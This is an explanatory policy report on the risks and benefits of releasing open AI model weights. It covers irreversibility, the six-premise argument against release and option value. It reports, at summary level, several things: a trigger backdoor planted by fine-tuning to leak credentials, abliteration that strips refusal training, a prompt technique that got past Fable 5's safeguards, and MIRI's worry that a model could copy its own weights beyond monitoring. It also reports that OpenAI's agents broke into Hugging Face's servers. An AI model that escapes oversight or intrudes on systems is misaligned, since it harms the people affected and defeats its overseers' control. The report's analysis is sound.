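# Explaining the irreversible risks of releasing AI model weights

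## What publishing a model's weights does

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, which together determine what it does. Developers of most of the strongest models keep the weights on their own or a partner's servers, and people use these closed models through an app or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online, so anyone can download, run and change the model. Copies spread quickly, and neither the developer nor a government can recall them. Companies, researchers and governments disagree about whether some models are too capable to publish. Those who think so have found the risk hard to explain, partly because the worst harms they fear lie in the future and the benefits are already here.

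A language model consists of a long series of arithmetic operations and the numbers that go into them, called weights. The weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them a little at a time, over an enormous quantity of text and code, until the output becomes useful. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The result is a set of files. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026), which fits on an external hard drive from an ordinary shop.

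### What a person can do with the files

Anyone who has the files can run the model on their own machines, without an account, and nobody else sees the questions or the answers. A consumer graphics card holds a few dozen gigabytes, which is too little for the largest models, and K3 needs a rack of data-centre chips. People without one can rent it or pay a company that hosts the model for them. Willison counted seven providers selling access to K3 on release day. Smaller open models also keep improving. As of August 2025, models that fit on a consumer graphics card were matching the best models from a year or less earlier, according to *Open-weight models*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress.

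The files also allow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a smaller set of chosen examples. This changes the weights, and so the model's behaviour, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Developers fine-tune models for minority languages, legal drafting or medical note-taking, and this is much of the appeal for people who could never afford to train a model from scratch. Fine-tuning can also make a model harmful. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open model from Alibaba using only a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. The altered model leaked a software project's credentials when the trigger appeared in its input.

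A modified copy of a model is as easy to share as the original, and licences often permit sharing it. For example, Amazon's licence for its open model Ergo lets users modify and redistribute it, including commercially, if they follow an acceptable use policy (Business Standard, *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*). But a developer who cannot see who is running a model can do little to enforce such a policy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, whose open models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence expressly prohibited it.

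"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source", though people often use them interchangeably. A fully open-source release would also include the training data and code, which most publishers of weights withhold. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), James Landay of Stanford University calls the usual practice "open distribution" because users can run the model but cannot find out what went into it.

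### Which safeguards survive

Every request to a closed model passes through servers that the developer or its partner controls, and most current protections depend on that. The developer can filter questions and answers, watch for suspicious patterns, ban accounts and fix a weakness for all users at once. Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, found people using Claude in ways that could have supported the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A developer can also take a closed model offline entirely. Stanford HAI reported that a US Commerce Department order forced Anthropic to do this with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in 2026.

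The developer can't apply these measures to a copy on somebody else's computer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that no one can universally apply monitoring, automatic filters or user bans once the weights are public. It describes the loss of these safeguards as permanent.

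Published weights carry only the safeguards that the developer trained into them. For most models, that mainly means refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Because this behaviour is stored in the weights, anyone who can change them can weaken or remove it. Özcan and colleagues say that doing so takes minimal cost and effort. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of two leading open models. People who want an unrestricted model don't have to make one themselves. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version with the safeguards stripped out. Microsoft and NVIDIA also warn, in joint guidance summarised by Help Net Security, that fine-tuning or compressing a model may accidentally weaken its safeguards without affecting its performance, so the user may not notice.

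Publishing a model's weights weakens some safeguards more than others. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open model are "effectively meaningless", which is about right for refusals. It is less true when the developer leaves dangerous material out of the training, so that the model never fully acquires the ability. Moonshot removed data and exercises related to hacking from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

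That is a modest reduction, and the filtered model still outperformed its predecessor. Filtering the training data still has promise, though. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which it was ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added afterwards, although it may have weakened some useful abilities. They add that nobody can yet reliably measure how well such defences work against real attackers.

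Organisations that run an open model can replace some of the safeguards they lose. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise them to install their own input filters, output checks and access limits, and a bank that follows this advice may be about as well protected as it would be with a closed model. These measures don't stop someone who downloads the model to misuse it, because that person decides whether to switch them on.

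### The leading open models in late 2026

Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, Fortune (2026) described it as the largest open-weight language model available. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in the autumn. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are the other main Chinese publishers. In the United States, Meta, Google and OpenAI have both open and closed models. On 1 December, Amazon (2026) released Ergo, which is now the strongest American open model.

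Moonshot's case helps explain why a company would give away such an expensive model. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the customers Moonshot could not. Moonshot also requires any business that sells access to K3 and takes in more than 20 million dollars a year to sign a separate agreement with it before any commercial use, as Willison pointed out.

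How far open models trail closed ones depends on what one measures. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on a general index of ability and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, and the gap had grown to 93 days; for Ergo it was 177. Other researchers have looked at particular skills or, as in *How far behind are open models?*, compared tests whose contents are public with tests whose contents are secret.

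| Source | What the tests measure | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | 17 benchmarks of various skills | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

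The gap is probably wider on private tests because developers, deliberately or not, tune their models to questions they can see. Results that Amazon published with Ergo fit this explanation. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model, scored 75.2. On Amazon's own unpublished test of very long tasks, Kimi scored 13.1 and Claude 72.6. "Three months behind" is accurate for a general index but badly misleading for some kinds of work, and a speaker who uses the figure should say which they mean. These comparisons leave out closed models that laboratories have built but not released, so the distance to the best model in existence is larger than the table shows, by an amount outsiders cannot know.

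The gap could widen because the United States has tightened Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, and American developers have made it harder for rivals to train new models on the outputs of theirs. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* estimates a gap of up to nine months if both measures work. AISI regards the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. On that view, widening the gap from three months to nine would help defenders a good deal, but they would still face a deadline as long as someone keeps publishing weights.

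### What openness is good for

Lower cost is the benefit that users notice first. AISI compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. At advertised prices, a task cost $12.50 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The saving was smaller in another pair, where a task cost $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Competition among hosts probably helps keep prices down, since any company with the hardware can offer the same model.

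Privacy matters more to organisations with sensitive records, which can run an open model without sending anything to an outside firm. The weights also give researchers access that a chat window cannot. They can study a model's internal workings, look for flaws and repeat one another's experiments on a version that stays the same. Some of AISI's own safety research depends on this access. Bengio and colleagues add that without open weights, communities in poorer regions risk missing out on much of what AI offers.

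Openness can also help defenders, as Microsoft, NVIDIA and other companies argued in an open letter in July 2026. For example, after AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into its servers, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, tried to investigate with advanced closed models. Those models' guardrails wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open models instead, CBS News reported.

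Publishing weights also makes users less dependent on suppliers. The provider of a closed model can raise its price, change its behaviour or retire it without the customer's consent. Landay cites the order that took Anthropic's models offline as a preview of how access to closed AI could become leverage in a trade dispute, harming the people who rely on it. A business with its own copy of an open model would have kept working that day, as would anyone using a copy to do harm.

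## The argument against release, step by step

The case against publishing a powerful model's weights comes down to six premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone can obtain weights that a developer has published.
2. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.
3. Nobody can undo the publication.
4. Some coming model will be able to help people cause mass harm.
5. That harm outweighs the benefits of publishing the model, including its uses in defence.
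6. Withholding the weights would change the outcome.

Therefore, the developer of such a model should not publish its weights.

The conclusion applies only to models that could help cause mass harm, so a person can accept it and still want developers to publish most models. It also leaves options between publishing the weights and keeping them entirely private, such as a staged release, access for vetted researchers and downloads for approved users. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a developer publishes a model if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, including the risk from versions that other people have uncensored or fine-tuned for harm. If the model crosses a red line, the developer suspends the release and re-evaluates it.

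### MIRI's 2024 submission

In February 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public about the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights (NTIA, 2024). It received 362 comments, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. One came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) is an early statement of nearly the whole argument against release.

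MIRI began by conceding that the AI systems of the day were probably not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It even counted outside researchers' work with open weights as a reason to make those models more open. It wanted to set a precedent for later models.

Developers had published model weights many times, and other weights had leaked, including those of Meta's first LLaMA model. Users could remove safety training at minimal cost. Releasing weights was irreversible, and afterwards "any actor can use them, no matter how malicious or incautious".

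MIRI wrote at greater length about what future models might do. It feared that people would use them to design weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that a model might copy its own weights to a place where nobody could monitor it. A large developer might learn to prevent that, but a small one that had downloaded the same model might not bother. MIRI also argued that no test could reliably rule out a dangerous ability, even after training. Better prompts, added tools and fine-tuning keep revealing new abilities in old models. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer respond to such a discovery as it could with a closed model.

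MIRI therefore proposed that developers publish weights only if they can be confident that this will not cause significant harm. This is stricter than the six premises require, because the developer has to show that a model is safe, rather than someone arguing from the premises having to show that it is dangerous. For misuse, MIRI said a model could pass if evaluators used every available enhancement to get help with dangerous tasks and still failed. But it also wrote that there was no way to know the true limits of a model's abilities. Taken literally, that would make the test impossible to pass, so a critic could fairly ask whether MIRI would clear any future model.

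The submission is weakest on whether withholding the weights would change the outcome. MIRI pointed out that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability was halving about every eight months, so more and more groups would be able to train and publish equivalent models. If so, one developer's restraint only delays their release. MIRI's remedy was government oversight of all developers, which in practice meant American ones. It also estimated, from a single pair of models, that open models were about two years behind closed ones. The gap is now about three months on a general index, so the delay would be much shorter than MIRI expected.

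### Where listeners stop

An inferential gap is the set of steps a listener doesn't yet accept but must accept before a conclusion makes sense. In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that people explaining something unfamiliar tend to go back one step when they need to go back two or more. For example, a biologist can defend evolution to a physicist by calling it the simplest explanation, but someone who has never learned why scientists value simplicity will find the argument weak and the biologist overconfident. Yudkowsky attributed this habit to our ancestors' life in small bands where everyone shared background knowledge. That explanation is speculative, but his advice to start from what the audience already accepts doesn't depend on it.

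A short request can leave out more of the argument than the speaker realises. Holly Elmore, who organised a protest at Meta's San Francisco office in 2023, thought that "Meta, don't share your model weights" was a simple message, but she recalled in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* that it caused an astonishing amount of confusion. The slogan didn't explain why Meta's restraint would matter if others could publish something similar, and one critic even took her to be making the insulting claim that foreign companies could not build models as powerful as Meta's.

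Different audiences tend to get stuck at different steps, though there are plenty of exceptions.

Newcomers often get stuck on premises 1 and 2, which cover how people get the weights and what happens to the safeguards. Someone who has only used a chatbot in a browser may assume that the company can always see what users are doing and step in. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is for people in policy who keep hearing about open weights but aren't sure how the risk arises. It starts with where the model is stored, then covers abliteration, a technique for removing refusal training. CBS News found more than 8,000 results for "abliterated" on Hugging Face.

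This step is the easiest to explain to a listener, since the facts are simple and anyone can check them. It is more accurate to say that users can remove most of the safeguards on today's open models than that "anyone can remove the safeguards", which is slightly too strong. The same post describes an experiment called Deep Ignorance, in which researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. The models scored close to chance on tests of that knowledge, and they stayed well below unfiltered models even after further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of the missing material. However, they could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for instance through a search tool.

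**Many machine-learning researchers question premise 4**, the claim that some coming model will be able to help people cause mass harm. Researchers from Stanford and Princeton submitted a comment on the same day as MIRI. Stanford HAI (2024) asked the government to consider marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add to that from closed models and existing tools such as search engines. A person can ask for this comparison without denying that dangerous models will come.

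In August 2025 OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b on practical know-how and troubleshooting in biological work. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.ai, poses a major cyberattack risk, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of MIT Technology Review's coverage. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it sells closed models, and a high test score doesn't show that a model could be used to carry out an attack. Still, a sceptic now has to dispute particular measurements, whereas in 2024 even MIRI agreed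 that current models were probably safe.

Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a model to "help" someone make a biological weapon. A researcher may object that the knowledge is already in books and papers. Nageswaran, in *Open weight AI has already diffused across the world*, accepts this but replies that secrecy was never the main protection, because making a weapon also takes training, tacit skill and a lot of trial and error. On this view, a capable model can be dangerous even if it contains only public information, because it can give a beginner the guidance that a mentor would.

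**Many security specialists dispute premise 5**, that the harm outweighs the benefits. They are used to publishing flaws and sharing tools, and they expect access to help defenders as well as attackers. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, three large security companies, signed the July open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect and respond to the threats. Many of the signatories also benefit commercially from cheap open models, though that doesn't make their argument wrong.

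Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered three days later in a statement on Anthropic's website. He thought it at least as likely that attackers would gain more than defenders, citing biology as an example. A capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Nageswaran opposes bans on open models for most harms, because defenders can block and patch a computer virus, but he makes an exception for models that can help design a pathogen. So premise 5 is fairly weak if the feared harm is hacking and much stronger if it is a pandemic. If a speaker says only "mass harm", a security specialist may think of hacking.

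The benefits in premise 5 also go beyond security. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees government restrictions as a greater risk because they would harm innovation and liberty. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power.

**People focused on China tend to reject premise 6**, that withholding the weights would change the outcome. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026), the chief technology officer of Mozilla, points out that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and other companies with leading open models are mostly outside the US government's reach, and concludes that there is no single kill switch. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) similarly told the NTIA that restrictions would fail to reduce the risk and would make the United States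 less competitive.

Krikorian goes too far when he writes that a developer can cut off only its own customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. The people Anthropic banned over possible work on biological weapons were its customers.

His main point is harder to answer. On Raschka's index in early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 84 days ahead of Amazon's Ergo. If Moonshot had withheld K3.1 Pro, the best open model would still have been at least as good as Ergo, so by this rough estimate, withholding it would have delayed open models by at most 84 days. A longer delay would require several publishers, some of them Chinese, to withhold their models. Amodei thinks limited cooperation may be possible on biological weapons, since China has its own reasons to fear them. He also wants the United States to stop selling China powerful chips, which would slow the training of models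 beyond the reach of US law. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that such controls can work, but only at the right chokepoints.

### How sure one has to be

Someone can find each of the six premises convincing and still consistently think that the argument as a whole probably fails. Suppose they are 85% confident in each premise. If the premises are independent, the probability that all six are true is 0.85⁶, or about 38%.

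Learning whether one premise is true tells you something about the others, so the premises are not independent. Being 85% confident in each of the six is therefore compatible with anything from 10% to 85% confidence that all six are true. The figure is 85% if the premises are either all true or all false, and 10% if no two can be false at once. Some premises tend to be true together. If AI becomes very good at biology, a coming model is more likely to be able to help cause mass harm, and the harm is also more likely to outweigh the benefits. In other cases, what makes one premise more likely makes another less likely. If training becomes cheap, dangerous models will arrive sooner, but withholding any one of them will matter less because somebody else can publish an equivalent. To account for these links, one can estimate how likely each premise is *if the earlier ones are true*, and then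 multiply the estimates.

Giving all six steps the same probability is also odd, because the first three are close to established facts, with the caveat about filtered training data. Multiplying 99% for each of those three and 85% for each of the others gives about 60%.

Joe Carlsmith used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a long report on whether AI systems might permanently disempower humanity. He gave his first three premises probabilities of 65%, 80% and 40%, which multiply to about 21%. He also listed ways in which such estimates go wrong. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises are true, so they treat the steps as more independent than they are. They rarely give any step a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more steps makes it look weaker. The conclusion may also be true even if a premise is false. For example, a model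 that can't help cause a catastrophe might still make fraud and extortion so easy that its developer ought to withhold it. Carlsmith adds that using very few premises has the opposite problem, because it hides how many things have to be true.

A product below 50% need not defeat the argument, because a decision also depends on the size of what one might gain or lose. Let *p* be the probability that the whole argument holds, *H* the net harm that publication would then cause, and *B* the net benefit of publishing if the argument fails. On average, withholding the weights is better when

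*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

If the chance of harm is 38%, the harm has to be about 1.6 times as large as the benefit to outweigh it, and if the chance is 10%, it has to be 9 times as large. A pandemic that killed millions would be large enough in both cases to outweigh a few months of cheaper AI. One reader of the *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* argued, about advanced AI in general, that almost nobody would board a plane to visit their family if its engineers saw a more than 10% chance of catastrophic failure.

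This reasoning has limits. If a guessed one-in-a-million chance were enough, anybody could forbid anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Withholding can also lose large benefits. If Seger is right about the concentration of power, *B* is much bigger than the savings on AI bills. *H* includes only the harm that withholding would prevent. If another company would publish an equivalent model 84 days later, *H* is the harm people would do in those 84 days, plus any later harm that defenders could prevent by using the time to prepare.

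## What exactly cannot be undone

Few people dispute premise 3, that nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights. But people use "irreversible" for four different things: nobody can recall the copies, the developer no longer controls the safeguards, other people may later find ways to make the model more capable, and some of the harm that people do with it may be permanent.

The claim about copies is close to certain, but the claim about harm is a forecast. If a speaker warns of "irreversible risks" without saying which claim they mean, listeners who doubt the forecast may reject both.

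### Copies

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls open releases "one-directional" because private weights can become public later but not the reverse. Z.ai, which wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, put the weights of its model GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face on 28 August 2026. By early September the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, showed 410,074 downloads in the past month and 37 compressed versions. Far fewer people than that hold a copy, since some of the downloads must be repeats or automated, but one copy is enough to put a model back online.

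Someone who has a copy of a model may still lack the hardware to run it. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German news report, puts the minimum for running the model at 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. Most people who want a model of that size use a hosting company, and a government could order hosts and download sites to remove it. According to the framework, identity checks and monitoring are likely to shift to these platforms once the developer has lost control. Such measures would stop many casual users but do little against well-funded groups with their own chips and a saved copy, which the framework describes as the main source of risk from the largest open models. Nobody can recall a published model, but governments and platforms can still limit who uses it.

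### Safeguards

When somebody finds a weak safeguard in an open model, the publisher can only upload a repaired version and hope that people switch to it. Companies that have built products on the old version may not switch, and anyone who wants to exploit the weakness will keep it.

Developers have also tried to remove hazardous knowledge from trained models, a technique called unlearning. According to the framework, researchers defeated leading versions of it by fine-tuning the models on as few as ten unrelated examples. Unlearning had made the knowledge harder to reach but had not removed it from the weights.

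Safeguards could remain in place even after a developer loses control of the copies. Some researchers are working on tamper-resistant models, whose safeguards would take nearly as much work to remove as training the model again. Copies of such a model would still spread, but the safeguards would spread with them. Others are working on encrypted weights that run only with an authorised key, which would give the developer something like a recall. The framework describes both ideas as promising, but so far nobody has made tamper resistance reliable or shown that the encryption works on a leading model.

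### Abilities

Z.ai's models support MIRI's warning that people keep finding new abilities in old models. The company released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 with weights that anyone could download. Two months later it unveiled GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model. According to *GLM-5.3*, every gain came from post-training, the training a developer does after the base model is finished. Z.ai tested both models on finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks.

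| Z.ai's test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench: exploiting flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym: exploits built within two hours, out of 869 tasks | 29 | 105 |

Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, but its skill at exploiting them grew more than the company intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Someone who tested GLM-5.2 in June would have seen only the lower scores and could not have known how much more capable the same base model could become.

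Anyone with a copy of GLM-5.2 could in principle have tried something similar, but it would have taken a lot of work. The training used more simulated workspaces than Z.ai's developers could build, so the company had AI agents build some. A hobbyist could not do this, though a rival laboratory or a government could.

Other improvements need no training. With the same weights, Kimi K3 completed 36 ExploitGym tasks when it had two hours for each and 70 when it had six.

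An old model's hidden potential matters less once a better open model is available, because anyone who wants a stronger hacking tool will probably start with the newer one. It matters most for the strongest open model at any given time, whose publisher also has the hardest decision to make.

Tests before release can't settle that decision because they can't rule out hidden abilities. MIRI argued this in 2024, and David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons much the same in February 2026, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The framework calls for judging an open model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it through fine-tuning, and for treating it as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. That is sensible, but testers can only try the methods they know about.

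### Harm

Some of the harm that people could do with an open model is reversible. A company can restore its files from a backup, and a bank can refund stolen money, but nobody can bring back people killed by a pandemic. Publishing a model's weights might lead only to reversible harm, or to none, while a closed model might help someone do permanent harm before its developer notices.

Permanence is a reason against publishing only when there is also a real chance of a large loss, because then nobody can correct the mistake. Nobody can recall a mathematical proof or a chemistry textbook either, and hardly anyone minds.

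### Two models that a company could withdraw

Anthropic had to withdraw two closed models in June 2026, which shows how much control a developer keeps over closed models. On 9 June it had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners in cyber defence. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for every customer. Anthropic went further than the order required because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

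The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complied but objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a narrow finding. It later tested other models, including weaker ones of its own and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration. This is the company's own account, and Anthropic had a strong interest in getting its product back.

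Over the next two and a half weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but it also flags more harmless coding requests than before. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day, 19 days after the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). His letter required Anthropic to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. He could also reimpose the restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

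*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, another DeepLearning.AI article, pointed out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the order. If someone had found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2 that week, Z.ai could have deleted the files from its own page and uploaded a better version, but it could not have changed or switched off the copies people already had.

Anthropic could not undo everything either. Customers had used Fable 5 for three days and could keep any code or advice they had obtained. If someone had stolen the weights in that time, disabling the models would not have affected the stolen copy. Withdrawing a closed model restores the developer's control over later use if the weights are still secure.

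### What it is worth to wait

The economics of irreversible decisions comes partly from arguments about wilderness. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that someone could develop now or leave alone. Nobody knows how much the wilderness will be worth to people later, and nobody can restore it once it is gone. They showed that leaving it alone has extra value if people may learn more in the meantime. Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year. The OECD credits all three economists with the idea of quasi-option value, which it defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This report calls it "option value".

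Suppose that publishing a model's weights brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that the model proves dangerous in period two and causes a loss of 150 instead of a benefit. A developer that waits keeps the weights private in period one, learns whether the model is dangerous, and publishes only if it is not. A recallable release would bring the benefit from the start and let the developer withdraw the model before it did any damage.

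| Choice | Period one | Period two if safe (90%) | Period two if dangerous (10%) | Value on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, no recall | 10 | 10 | −150 | 10 + 9 − 15 = 4 |
| Wait and learn | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Release now, with recall | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 + 9 = 19 |

Releasing now is worth 4, and never releasing is worth 0. A developer who checked only whether the benefits outweighed the risks would release now, although that is the worst choice in the table. The developer loses 15, the difference between 4 and 19, because it cannot recall the model.

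The payoff of 9 from waiting comes entirely from learning. Without new information, publishing in period two would be worth 9 − 15 = −6 on average, so the developer would keep the weights private and get 0.

These numbers are invented, and fairly small changes reverse the result. Releasing now is better than waiting if the benefit lost by waiting (10 here) is larger than the average loss from danger (15 here). With a 5% chance of danger instead of 10%, releasing now is worth 12 and waiting is worth 9.5. Above 12.5%, releasing now is worth less than zero, so a developer would have reason to refuse even without considering option value. Option value therefore stops an otherwise attractive release only if the chance of danger is between about 6.7% and 12.5%. Anyone who applies the argument to a real model still has to estimate how likely and how severe the danger is.

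The same reasoning counts against a permanent ban. Waiting and then publishing a safe model is better than never publishing it, however likely the danger seemed at the start, unless it was certain.

### When waiting is a mistake

The calculation's assumptions all favor waiting, since the developer learns the truth with certainty and in time, and loses only one period's benefit. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a rival will publish an equivalent model in the meantime.

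Suppose instead that tests during the wait catch only some dangerous models, but never flag a safe one. Waiting is worth 6 if they catch 80% of dangerous models, which is still better than releasing now, but only 1.5 if they catch half. To make waiting the better choice, they must catch more than two-thirds. Krueger's remark suggests that real tests may catch fewer than that, especially when the dangerous abilities depend on training methods nobody has invented yet.

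The source of the information also matters. Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn more as time passed, whether or not anyone developed the land. This is partly true of AI. Researchers will keep finding new attacks and training methods on models that are already public, and a developer can try these on its private model before deciding whether to release it. But outsiders may be able to find some of a model's flaws only by studying its own weights. If so, the developer could learn very little by keeping the weights on its server for a year, and giving them to vetted researchers would be better. Full publication would let more people learn more, but too late to reverse the release of that model, so the lessons could only help with the next one.

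A recallable release has a similar weakness, because it is worth 19 only if the developer notices the danger before any harm occurs. If a third of the loss has happened by the time the developer withdraws the model, the release is worth 14. If two-thirds has happened, it is worth 9, the same as waiting. A developer who plans to act only after a disaster accepts some of that loss in advance.

Delaying release can also mean losing more than one period's benefit. Defenders may miss flaws that the model would have found, and users may sign long contracts with a closed supplier. In the example, releasing now is the better choice if the extra loss is more than 5. The loss also depends heavily on the length of the delay. Strong open models overtake one another within months, so a two-week delay uses up little of a model's useful life, while a year's delay could use up nearly all of it.

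**The objection I find hardest to dismiss** is that waiting may be irreversible as well.

The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can also be irreversible, such as money spent on fishing fleets, which have few other uses. With AI, the worry is mostly about power. If only a handful of companies have the strongest models, they may gain customers and political influence that they keep even after someone else publishes an equivalent.

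A foreign government may also have the power to switch off a closed model, which was Landay's worry about the order against Anthropic. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for the European Union to secure its own AI.

Nobody can recall model weights once they have been downloaded, whereas a legislature can repeal a restriction on releasing them. This difference shrinks if the companies that benefit from the restriction grow strong enough to defend it. A delay of a few weeks with a fixed end is unlikely to entrench those companies, but an indefinite ban might. The value of keeping options open is therefore a much better argument for short, informative delays than for open-ended ones.

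### GLM-5.3's two weeks

A staged release is a compromise between publishing the weights immediately and waiting. The developer opens access step by step and publishes the weights last, so it can reverse every earlier step. Customers get some of the benefits in the meantime, but not the privacy and independence of having their own copy.

When Z.ai unveiled GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners tested the model in controlled environments. Customers could use it through Z.ai's own services before the weights were public, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. Z.ai released the weights on 28 August. The framework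 presents this as a practical example of staged release, though Z.ai was not a neutral judge of its own launch.

There is little sign that the two weeks made the model less capable of attacks. The page published with the weights gives a CyberGym score of 84.5%, the same score Z.ai announced at launch. The company may have strengthened the model's refusals, but users can remove those, and Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model.

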